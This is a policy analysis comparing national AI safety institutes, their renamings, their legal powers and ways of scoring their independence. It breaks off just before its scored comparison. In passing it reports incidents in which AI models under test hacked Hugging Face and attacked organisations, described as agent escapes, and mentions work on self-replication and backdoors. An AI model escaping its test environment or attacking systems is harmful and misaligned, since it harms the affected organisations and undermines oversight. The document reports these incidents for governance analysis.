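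In February 2025, Britain changed its institute's name much more than its mandate. In the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, promised that the institute's work "won't change". The release also ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech and announced a new team on criminal misuse, to work with the interior ministry on problems such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The government therefore dropped bias, which had been among the evaluation priorities of 2023, and added criminal misuse. Freedom of speech had not been one of those priorities, so ruling it out removed nothing from the mandate and was probably meant for a political audience. Fortune (2025) compared Kyle's remarks with calls that week for governments to be less risk-averse about AI.

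Ian Hogarth, who chairs the institute, said that its focus "from the start has been on security". The founding paper does not support this, since it put both safety and security in scope and made effects on society one of the four evaluation areas. Nor did the word "security" exclude the more speculative dangers. In a letter to the chair of Parliament's science committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. In the same letter, he instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing both open and closed models, wherever they came from.

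Later descriptions of the work support this reading. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, written after the renaming, lists six areas of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. The last two continue much of the earlier work on society, but not the work on discrimination. By then the institute had built 50 tasks to measure whether a model could copy itself across the internet, and more than 80 automated cyber evaluations. In mid-2026 it still named societal resilience and human influence among its research areas, along with alignment and control, which concern models that might act against their operators' wishes.

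The American renaming of June 2025 went further. Lutnick said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", and made the centre industry's main point of contact in government. MacKenzie, writing for an American advocacy group in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". That description fits the testing work, because voluntary agreements with developers and evaluations of dangerous capabilities both continued. However, the centre's tasks on foreign competition and foreign regulation went well beyond the evaluations and standards that Araujo and colleagues had listed in 2024.

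The new purpose also affected the centre's work. In May 2026, NIST announced that the centre had renegotiated its existing testing agreements to fit the commerce secretary's directives. Two months earlier, a presentation by NIST (2026) had listed five focus areas for the centre. The first was supporting the spread of AI through the American economy, and the others included tracking competition with China and secure deployment. Testing for dangerous capabilities was not a separate focus area.

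By contrast, the second American renaming, in autumn 2026, changed almost nothing but vocabulary. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six tasks in the same order, with "SI" in place of "AI". Its only other change is to replace references to NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which also works on AI standards, with "NIST staff". However, the executive order behind the new vocabulary asked officials to develop a possible new federal definition of super intelligence within 60 days, according to TechRadar. If that definition is narrower than the old one, the centre's mandate will cover fewer systems even if its task list stays the same.

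The biggest change in the centre's work came between the two renamings. In June 2026 the White House told it to stop publishing its model assessments while officials carried out a new executive order, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The centre went on testing for the government's own use. In November ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research. However, NIST has issued guidance under the new name, including a draft on how to measure how much AI helps people attempting harmful tasks, which is open for comment until February 2027.

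Publication is not on the American list of tasks, so comparing task lists would not have caught the order to halt it. It is on the British list. The founding paper made the exchange of information a core function and promised that the institute would make its work available to the world, so a similar order in London would have contradicted the mandate. Coders should therefore record publication as a separate task.

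Canada's renaming is harder to judge. Its institute's new name closely matches the International Network's, and Canada probably copied it. The institute's listed activity in 2024 was already evaluation, so the new name may describe the same work more exactly, but the only evidence for this is the names and one table entry.

The method does not work without an earlier task list. In May 2026 NIST renamed the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of some 280 companies, universities and other organisations, as the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium and announced a changed scope. But FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* notes that the agency had never made public the group's meetings, goals or achievements, so outsiders cannot tell how much changed. The consortium also shows why coders should read past headings. One of its six new task groups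 has "bias" in its title, but according to ExecutiveGov it will work with an intelligence research agency on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and flawed reasoning, so that analysts can use language models. This work concerns the reliability of a government tool, so it should not be coded under bias and rights.

### Overlap with standards bodies

Critics complained that the first institutes duplicated the work of existing organisations, especially the bodies that write technical standards. The complaint is partly fair in the United States, where NIST was developing standards long before it had an AI institute. In his statement, Lutnick addressed this by telling the centre to work with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which left two parts of the agency with similar work and no clear division of responsibilities.

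The word "standards" also covers tasks that need not compete with one another. An institute can find out by experiment which way of testing a model gives reliable results and write it up as voluntary guidance. A standards organisation can then turn the guidance into an agreed text, and a regulator can require companies to follow it. Araujo and colleagues place Japan and the United States at the lighter end of this range and the EU at the other, where the AI Office's standards feed into regulation.

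NIST's reorganised consortium is an example of this division. One of its task groups will write "zero drafts", or preliminary versions of standards, and submit them to the standards process run by the private sector. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose something similar for the United Kingdom. The institute would help set competence requirements for firms that test AI, and the existing UK Accreditation Service would certify the firms that meet them. These examples suggest that overlap depends mainly on how the mandate is worded. A mandate to "develop standards" invites disputes, which can be avoided by naming the stage at which the institute's work ends.

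### How broad should a mandate be?

Arguments about how broad an institute's mandate should be involve two separate questions, how many risks it should study and whether it should also promote AI.

One argument for limiting an institute to a narrow range of risks is that its staff can only take on so much. The British institute has drawn technical experts into government although it pays less than the private sector, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri call them its most critical asset and say it must not overstretch them. Under its research agenda, the institute favours new subjects where the risks could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, where the most advanced models make those risks especially serious, and where a government laboratory is well placed to reduce them.

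Much discrimination by computer fails the second condition. Rost's example is COMPAS, a simple statistical program that American courts use in sentencing. Journalists at ProPublica found that it wrongly marked Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as others. Experts on frontier models have no advantage over a court or a statistician in examining such a program.

When Britain excluded bias, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute quickly objected. He was "deeply concerned" and warned that a whole range of harms might go unaddressed, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Kyle replied that the ministry was dealing with bias elsewhere, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance, which means checking that AI systems do what they should.

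The best reply to Kyle is that neither programme gets the newest models before release. If a general-purpose model gives worse answers to some groups, and thousands of companies then build on it, the institute is the public body best able to find the fault early. It would not have to do the work alone, since the 2023 paper set out plans to build on research at the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

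In practice the British mandate has not stayed as narrow as the announcement implied. The AI Security Institute set up its Societal Resilience Team in response to problems such as chatbots that have influenced young people towards self-harm and AI tools that undermine learning in schools. If the institute has the capacity to work on these everyday harms, it could probably also examine biased answers from the same models. The staffing argument is a good reason to keep the institute away from older and simpler systems, but it doesn't do much to justify excluding bias in the systems the institute already tests.

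The second argument concerns promotion. Araujo and colleagues also report criticism that the first institutes might neglect innovation and national competitiveness, and they thought a broader model could appeal to more countries, particularly developing ones. A body that is useful to industry gains allies too. When the White House curbed the American centre in June 2026, OpenAI was among the companies that defended it to officials. Promotion does not seem to have stopped the centre from testing American models.

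But a body that must help American AI succeed abroad has a reason to play down faults in it. The centre's task list is already lopsided, since it includes looking for back doors and other covert behaviour in adversaries' systems but not in American ones. An evaluator can manage this conflict by publishing results that others can check, but the centre has largely stopped doing so. Britain chose a simpler solution in 2023, putting promotion in the ministry and testing in the institute, and nothing since suggests that this made the institute less useful to companies.

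Cavanaugh and Camilleri's proposal would make that distinction a little less clear. They want the institute to support Britain's private assurance firms, which already account for 12,500 jobs, and they accept that this would require a political decision to widen its mandate. The conflict would be milder than the American one, because the institute would promote the testers, not the companies being tested. They also warn the institute against becoming a research funder, although it already manages more than £15 million in grants.

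Germany has not yet settled either question. Most of the proposals that Pralle and colleagues review would limit the institute to technical and scientific work but extend the risks it covers beyond cybersecurity to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and loss of control. But the government also wants the institute to assess opportunities, which could give it a stake in the technology's success.

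## What can each body make companies do?

A mandate defines what a body works on but places no duty on companies. A body's powers are what it can legally require of others and what happens if they refuse. Most AI safety institutes have no powers in this sense, yet companies still share unreleased models with them. A comparison therefore has to cover agreements and informal pressure as well as legal orders.

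### A ladder of powers

The ladder below ranks the ways a public body can influence an AI company, starting with those that are easiest to ignore.

1. Publish findings. The body tells the public what it found, and the company risks its reputation.
2. Test by agreement. The company lets the body examine a model and can withdraw its consent.
3. Press through purchasing or another regulator. A government buyer writes tests into its contracts, or a banking supervisor expects the banks it licenses to carry them out.
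4. Demand information. The company must hand over documents and faces a penalty if it refuses or misleads.
5. Compel testing. The company must open the model to the body or to experts whom the body appoints.
6. Order changes, fine the company or block the model.

A body can have the power on one rung without having the powers on the rungs below it. For example, the American centre kept testing models by agreement after the White House told it in June 2026 to stop publishing its assessments. A coder should therefore record each rung separately and use the highest one only as a summary.

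We also distinguish a body's own powers, which a law or founding decision assigns to its staff, from those of the ministry above it. The ministry may have much stronger powers and use them without consulting the body. Germany's institute, for instance, has no power over companies, although the two agencies at its core are both regulators. The European case is less clear because the AI Act gives powers over model developers to the European Commission, and the AI Office is only one part of the Commission. The office's staff supervise developers, and the Commission imposes any fine. We count these powers as the office's own because enforcing the rules for general-purpose models is its assigned task and no other department shares it.

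| Body | What it can do itself | Powers elsewhere in the same government | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| European AI Office | Everything up to fines and withdrawal of a model, acting for the Commission | National authorities enforce the rules for most other AI systems | December 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Publish; test by agreement | Regulators act on uses of AI; ministers have new powers over chatbots | October 2026 |
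| US centre (CAISI until autumn 2026, then CAISSI) | Test by agreement | The Commerce Department can restrict a model's export | November 2026 |
| Canadian institute | Test by agreement | No binding duty to evaluate models | July 2026 |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Publish methods and guidance | Ministries set tests for government suppliers | July 2026 |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Publish methods and tools | No binding duty to evaluate models | July 2026 |
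| South Korean institute | Nothing that compels a company | The AI Basic Act binds companies; a ministry enforces it | July 2026 |
| German institute | Nothing that compels a company | Its two core agencies are regulators; EU law applies | August 2026 |

The pattern in the table also holds in countries it leaves out. Of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, eleven have a body that evaluates AI, and only the EU's can act on what it finds. Of the 136 provisions on evaluation in the dataset, six are in binding law. Only two of those, Article 55 of the EU AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's AI Basic Act, apply to the company that built the model. Ninety of the 136 rely at least partly on self-assessment, and thirty allow independent third-party assessment.

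Nearly half of the 144 bodies in the dataset have enforcement powers, but only four of the 31 designed specifically for AI do. Those four are the EU AI Office, two federal bodies in the United Arab Emirates, and a Kenyan commissioner's office that so far exists only in a bill. The power to punish companies therefore belongs mostly to older regulators.

### Pressure without a legal order

Japan has no binding law on general-purpose AI, but its ministries can still press companies through government purchasing. A 2026 guideline requires suppliers of generative AI to complete check sheets covering conformity and testing. Officials verify a system before release and again after a major update to the model. The requirements bind only companies that sell to the government, and the ministries, not the Japanese institute, apply them.

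The Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies also obey ministry guidance, and gave the screening of telecommunications suppliers on national-security grounds as the model case. The ministry's guidance named no company, but everybody understood which one it meant. This is one interviewee's account, and it describes firms that deal with the same ministry year after year. An American developer with little business in Japan has less reason to obey. Japan's ministries therefore belong on the third rung, and the institute would reach it only if the ministries wrote its tests into their requirements.

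Financial supervisors use the same kind of pressure. Schwab and colleagues found five documents on AI from financial authorities or their advisers, in the Emirates, South Korea, Britain, Israel and India. None creates a statutory duty, but Schwab and colleagues count 15 of the 21 provisions as enforceable, because a supervisor can raise the matter at its next meeting with a bank. This pressure is limited because it reaches the bank using a model and seldom the company that made it. Across all sectors, only four provisions concern evaluation of the general-purpose model itself, and none of them is enforceable.

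Unlike Japan, South Korea imposes binding duties to assess and manage risk. Its AI Basic Act applies them to "AI business operators", a category that includes both developers and companies that deploy their models. But the institute has no part in enforcing these duties. Its testers can report a dangerous fault, and the ministry then has to decide whether the law covers it. The answer may be unclear, because the Act refers to matters like critical infrastructure, public health and fundamental rights but names none of the catastrophic dangers that other institutes study, such as help with weapons or loss of control. The Act also exempts AI used solely for defence or national security, and leaves the details to a presidential decree.

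The South Korean state ranks well above its AI safety institute on the ladder. Classifying countries only by whether they have a binding AI law would group South Korea with the EU, while classifying them only by their institutes would group it with Singapore.

### The top rung: the European Union

The strictest duties in the EU AI Act apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable general-purpose ones. Under Article 55, their developers must test them, including by adversarial testing, and assess and reduce the large-scale risks they pose. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists weapons-related incidents, loss of control, cyber-attacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights among those risks. The Act does not require an outside evaluator, so developers may do the testing themselves.

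A developer can show that it complies by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code, X has signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta has refused to sign, according to Soares (2026), *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. In the year between, the AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with developers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these dialogues as still the preferred first step, with formal powers reserved for cases they cannot settle.

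*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the office's formal powers as three steps. Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the office require technical documentation and other information, such as reports on a model and summaries of its training data. If this information is not enough, or if the independent experts on the Act's Scientific Panel issue an alert about a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the office evaluate the model. It can appoint outside experts and ask for access through the model's API or other technical means, including source code. Under Article 93, it can then require the developer to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or, in the extreme case, restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

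Before the second and third steps, the office may open a structured dialogue. If the developer offers commitments that deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their behaviour.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, that would be more than €9 billion. Article 101 sets the same ceiling for leaving requests unanswered or refusing access. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports this correctly, whereas Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1 per cent or €7.5 million, which Mondaq explains belongs to a different article, on AI systems. If the fine were that low, a rich company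 could pay it to avoid the first two steps.

A developer does not need the office's approval to put a model on the European market, although the office can later remove it.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before enforcement began. It kept the powers in Articles 91 to 93 and expanded what the office supervises. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the office alone now supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a chatbot from the company that trained the underlying model. The office also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Mondaq reports that, for systems the office alone supervises, a new Article 75a lets it inspect a provider's premises and interview people.

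Schwab and colleagues note that the Omnibus also deleted the Commission's power to give a code of practice general validity, which would have extended the code to companies that never signed it. The most detailed rules on testing frontier models therefore still bind only the signatories. The Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those that are part of regulated products, but neither delay affects the duties of model developers.

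The office used its new powers within weeks. Mondaq dates the first formal requests for information to 29 August, while *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Its author, Mätzler, is a lawyer whose firm represents model developers before the office, so the earlier date probably reflects when clients received theirs. One set of requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data and had stayed out of the informal dialogues.

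The documents were titled "Simple request for information", so they may not have been binding. Mondaq explains that, for AI systems, a company may ignore a simple request and risks a fine only if it gives a false or misleading answer, whereas a formal decision is stricter. However, it describes requests to model developers under Article 91 as binding. If the first requests were of the non-binding kind, companies could still ignore them in August without risking a fine.

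OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had attacked three organisations during testing. In October, the Commission asked both companies for details, including whether any EU organisation was affected, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. It planned to open formal proceedings as early as December, though the decision could slip to January. Some newspapers reported an investigation in October, but by early December the Commission had only sent requests and said it was "currently assessing" the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

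Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and the models were still being tested. A Commission official answered that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply if a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* calls this a broad interpretation that could lead to the first court cases. The companies have a reasonable argument, since a law about products on a market normally starts to apply when the product is sold. But Article 55 requires developers to assess serious risks, and a model breaking into other companies' systems during a test suggests a poor assessment. If the companies win, the office can act against a dangerous model only once customers have it.

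The office also lacks some of the means to use its fifth rung. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that in September the Commission was still building secure environments in which to test the most advanced models itself. Until these are ready, the office depends partly on contractors such as the American evaluator METR, which has a contract to help it assess loss-of-control risk, one of five such lots. According to Soares, the office had 145 staff in July, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed adding 38 more, subject to the 2027 budget. Pour Demain, a think tank cited by Christoph, recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

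### The United States: strong powers, but not for the testers

The American centre tests models under voluntary agreements, and Transformer reports that nobody in the federal government or the AI companies is legally obliged to heed its findings. In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website about the centre's new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

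An executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, built on the voluntary approach. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, it provides for the US government to preview certain models before other trusted partners. Companies may in principle decline. The threshold for which models are covered is classified, so outsiders cannot check whether a company has left one out.

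On 12 June, ten days after the executive order, the Commerce Department used its power over exports against Anthropic, which had released a model called Fable 5 three days earlier. The directive cited technologies essential to national security and followed a disagreement over a perceived flaw in the safeguards that adversaries might exploit. In a House of Lords debate recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), one peer complained that Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to make Fable and its more powerful relative, Mythos, unavailable to anyone who was not a US citizen. Anthropic took both models off the market until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

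The testing centre belongs to the same department, but its evaluations seem to have had little influence on the decision. Transformer reports that its head, Chris Fall, had a briefing on the models' technical capabilities and that the centre seems to have tested one of them days before they went offline. The decision came out of a contest between people close to the president, including the chief of staff, the treasury secretary and a former White House adviser on AI. The administration decided to delay and then approve OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in much the same way.

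The department reached the top rung of the ladder, while the centre stayed on the second. The export control was poorly suited to the purpose because it determines who may receive a technology and offers no procedure for examining a fault, setting a standard for the repair and releasing the model once the company has met it. The EU's powers are slower to use but include such a procedure. The US government showed that a government can block a model in an afternoon without a law on AI safety, provided that the developer is in its territory.

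The administration's new AI task force declared on 9 October that developers must also report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Until Congress acts, companies will probably obey such demands because of what happened in June.

Several bills would give the centre a firmer legal position. The most modest, the AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee took up in June 2026, would write the centre's existing tasks into law, raise its funding to $20 million and commission a study of whether it needs more authority or should leave NIST. The bill would not require companies to do anything. A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, would have the centre license private auditors and require frontier developers to use one, though developers could ignore the auditor's recommendations.

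By December 2026 three further proposals went much higher up the ladder. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in what else they would require:

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would add no binding federal safety standards, although the government could still block a dangerous model.
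- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others.

None of the three is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the MONITOR Act, the American regulator could make a developer wait for permission, which even the EU AI Office cannot do.

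### Britain: testing by consent under strain

The British institute has depended on companies' consent since 2023, and this seemed to work until the autumn of 2026. In June a minister told the Lords that it had been one of a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable before their release. Outsiders could not check how often companies refused. When asked in January whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had all provided their latest models, the government replied that it gives no "running commentary" on testing (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

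On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, which the British institute had not tested, to a group of approved partners. This was the first time a company had kept a major model from the institute before launch, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Comparable American organisations had access, and British officials feared a wider turn towards protectionism. The government avoided criticising Anthropic and pointed out that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release a week earlier.

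On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg the next day. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official justified it "because they're American companies" and said that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That is hard to reconcile with the British tests of GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, unless American officials had already finished testing it. The stated aim was to make sure that US systems were secure before sharing them with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

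Press accounts describe only a request from the White House. Anthropic appears to have complied, and its announcement of Mythos 5.1 had already limited the model to "a set of U.S. organizations". After the export order in June, companies had good reason to treat such a request as binding in practice, as Japanese firms are said to treat ministry guidance.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed itself and that developers could again give Britain early access. Narayan, the AI minister, confirmed this in a speech the next day. He had lobbied for the change, according to the Telegraph, and he credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a syndicated Bloomberg story, treats the outcome as a victory for the prime minister,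 Andy Burnham. The reported ban had lasted seventeen days, and it ended about six weeks after the release of Mythos 5.1.

Commentators drew different lessons from the episode before it ended. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, wrote that any British strategy relying on the institute for more than two years was "unserious", because the US government increasingly regards its lead in AI as a security asset. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, considered the episode a loss for safety in general and thought the British institute had more capacity than its American counterpart. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory.

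The reversal weakens McBride's argument a little, since the British government did recover access. But it did so through diplomacy at the highest level, which a government can't repeat for every model, and the settlement doesn't stop a later administration from making the same request.

Compulsory testing would not have solved this problem either. A country can enforce a duty to submit models for testing by keeping untested ones off its market, but Mythos 5.1 was not on the British market. Its developer also answered to a government that wanted the model kept at home. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing the older Mythos 5 in September after months of talks, but still had no access to Mythos 5.1. ENISA is separate from the AI Office and has none of its powers over developers, but those powers would have had the same limit, because the AI Act also regulates a market.

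### Should the testers hold the powers?

The case for giving testers powers is that they may find a fault and be unable to make the company fix it. Schwab and colleagues point out that nobody who tests a model under the British and Japanese arrangements can compel a change to it. In a Commons debate in May 2026, reported by Westminster Brief, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds said the British institute's pre-release analysis had not prevented the chatbot Grok from producing more than three million sexualised images. A minister had just told the House that Britain regulates AI where people use it, and that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 allowed the government to bring more chatbots under the rules on illegal content. Those rules apply to services already in public use. Testers might find such a fault earlier, but they can currently only ask the company to fix it.

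Dodds's example shows that voluntary testing did not prevent a harm, but it is weaker than it sounds because it does not show whether the testers had looked for that harm or could have stopped it. The criminal-misuse team that Britain announced in 2025 was supposed to deal with child sexual abuse images, a narrower subject than sexualised images in general.

The American case is a better argument for giving these bodies powers. Washington's decision to cut off Mythos and Fable shows what can happen when experts have no say in how officials use their authority. The testing centre had no power to compel companies, but the Commerce Department did and used it. A law requiring the department to obtain the centre's assessment and give reasons for departing from it would at least have put the evidence on the record.

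The usual argument against giving these bodies powers is that companies will share less with a body that can punish them, as interest groups warned when Germany was designing its institute. Engineers, for example, would presumably write fewer notes if they expected them to appear in a case file. Some evidence suggests that voluntary cooperation gives institutes unusual access. In October 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic both described voluntary work with the British and American institutes on strengthening their safeguards. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* links this work to the deep access developers had provided to their systems.

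But companies in Europe have not stayed away so far. Most of the leading developers signed the Code of Practice knowing that fines could follow a year later. Mätzler, who dealt with the office on behalf of developers, calls its approach before August very cooperative. The office had no formal powers during most of that cooperation, so the next year will be more informative.

A second objection is that enforcement is slow and takes up staff time. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, and in December the Commission was still reading replies to its questions. A regulator has to work slowly because a company can challenge a fine in court, and the regulator must be able to prove a breach. The British institute doesn't have to prove a breach before it publishes, and it disclosed misconduct by agents under test within weeks of recording it. If one small team had to do both jobs,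 the legal work would probably crowd out the research.

A third objection is political. When the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation. A European institute that fines American developers will be drawn into such disputes, and might lose the early access it needs for testing. Britain's experience in September suggests that an institute without powers can be drawn in too. Still, Narayan would have found it harder to get the request reversed if his institute had been fining OpenAI at the time.

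These objections apply mainly to the top rung. A right to see models and documents is easier to combine with research than a right to impose fines. It would also stop companies from choosing what testers see, which is the most arbitrary feature of testing by consent. Legislators could give an institute the powers on the fourth and fifth rungs, leave fines and withdrawals to a separate regulator, and require that regulator to answer the institute's findings in writing. The EU has a partial version of this division inside the AI Office, where the safety and compliance teams are separate units but report to the same management.

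Companies would still be somewhat less frank than in a voluntary relationship, because they would know that whatever they show the institute may reach the regulator. That loss seems acceptable where the legislature can regulate the developers, as it can in the United States. Britain would gain less. A statutory right of access would let the institute test models from a company that wants to sell in Britain but would rather avoid the tests. However, the company that caused the trouble in September was not selling the model in Britain.

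## How independent are they, and how can that be measured?

A body is independent to the extent that outsiders cannot direct its decisions. The outsiders who matter most here are its own government, the developers whose models it tests, and foreign governments. In June 2026, the White House told the American centre to stop publishing its assessments. The centre kept its official tasks and its agreements with companies, but it lost control over its own work.

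A body can be well protected from one of these and exposed to another. The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government, which gives the AI Office formal protection from member states' governments and the US government. But the office is part of the commissioners' administration, so it has no protection from them.

Formal independence is the protection written into law or founding documents, while de facto independence is freedom from direction in practice. According to *The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010), a body has de facto independence only if it forms its own preferences and can act on them. An institute whose staff choose what to test but need permission to publish can form a view but cannot act on it.

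### Two ways of scoring a statute

The usual method of measuring formal independence comes from research on central banks. *Policy credibility and delegation to independent regulatory agencies* (Gilardi, 2002) extended it to regulators of electricity, telecommunications, financial markets, food and medicines in seven European countries. The aim was to test the theory that governments give up control to make their promises believable. New investors have little reason to trust a minister's promise of fair treatment if the next minister can reverse it. A company deciding whether to give testers an unreleased AI model has a similar worry about the testers' promises.

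Gilardi's index consists of 21 questions, each with an answer between 0 and 1. A head with a term of more than eight years scores 1, a five-year term scores 0.6, and no fixed term scores 0. If nobody can dismiss the head, the score is 1. It falls to 0.67 if dismissal is possible only for reasons unrelated to policy, to 0.33 if the law is silent, and to 0 if the appointer can dismiss at will. The questions fall into five groups:

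- A: the agency head (six questions);
- B: the members of the management board (the same six questions);
- C: relations with government and parliament (four questions);
- D: finances and organisation (four questions);
- E: regulatory competences (one question).

The index is an average of averages. Each letter below stands for the mean of the answers in its group:

I = (A + B + C + D + E) / 5

The Belgian and Italian electricity regulators scored 0.75, Britain's telecoms regulator 0.74, and Germany's medicines institute 0.21. Where a ministry regulated directly, the score was 0.

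Gilardi gave each group of questions the same weight, so a question counts for more if its group is smaller. The question on dismissing the head counts for one thirtieth of the total, while the only question on competences counts for a fifth. Gilardi admitted that any weighting would be arbitrary and chose the simplest.

Hanretty and Koop, in *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies*, let the data set the weights instead. They treated independence as a hidden trait, much as exam designers treat ability. An examiner can't observe ability directly but can infer it from a pupil's answers, and can also find out which questions are hard and which have nothing to do with ability. In their model the regulators are the pupils and the clauses of their statutes are the answers:

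x*ᵢⱼ = αⱼ + βⱼθᵢ + εᵢⱼ

Here θᵢ is the formal independence of regulator i, and βⱼ measures how strongly the answer to question j depends on it. The term αⱼ raises or lowers all answers to that question, and εᵢⱼ is random error. Nobody can observe x* itself. A regulator's answer falls into category c when x* lies between two thresholds for that question:

γ(c−1) < x*ᵢⱼ ≤ γ(c)

Because the model estimates the thresholds, the step from a four-year to a five-year term need not count as much as the step from five years to six. In the first run, a regulator with a θ of about 1 had an even chance of having a law that formally declared it independent. A regulator needed a θ of about 2 to have an even chance of sharing control over its internal organisation.

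Hanretty and Koop surveyed 175 regulators online. They checked the answers of twenty European competition authorities against the statutes, and the two agreed well (0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Four questions were unrelated to the hidden trait or pointed the wrong way: who appoints the head, who appoints the board, what the agency owes to parliament, and whether it alone regulates its sector. The finding on appointments is surprising because every earlier index that Hanretty and Koop knew of included them. One explanation is that a legislature that chooses board members may fill the board with partisans.

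They also objected to treating a law's silence as a sign of weakness, because an agency whose law said nothing about dismissal could be more independent than one whose law gave explicit but weak protection against it.

The hidden-trait model suits a large group of varied agencies, but it can't be estimated on a dozen AI institutes with nearly identical answers. Hanretty and Koop's definition also excludes most of these institutes, since it covers only bodies that regulate and are not subordinate to elected politicians. Gilardi's average is easier to apply to them, provided the questions that failed the later test are removed.

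### Why powers have to come out

Gilardi's question on competences gives 1 to an agency that alone regulates its sector and 0 to one with a purely advisory role. The ladder of powers already records this, so an index of independence that included it would count powers twice and make a strong enforcer look independent merely because it is strong.

Hanretty and Koop make the general point that an agency with few powers may be free to decide how to use them, while one with many may have to act under orders. A measure that combines powers with independence also cannot show whether governments keep tighter control over agencies to which they give more power.

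Taking out competences leaves four of the five groups, and the other three questions that failed come out of those. None of the AI bodies scored below has a management board of the kind Gilardi had in mind, so the board's group falls away too, which leaves three:

J = (H + R + F) / 3

H covers the head's term, dismissal, freedom to hold other government posts, renewal (for fixed terms only) and whether the law requires the head to be independent. R covers whether a founding document declares the body independent, its obligations to the government, and who can overturn its decisions. F covers the source and control of the budget, internal organisation, and staffing.

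### Four bodies scored

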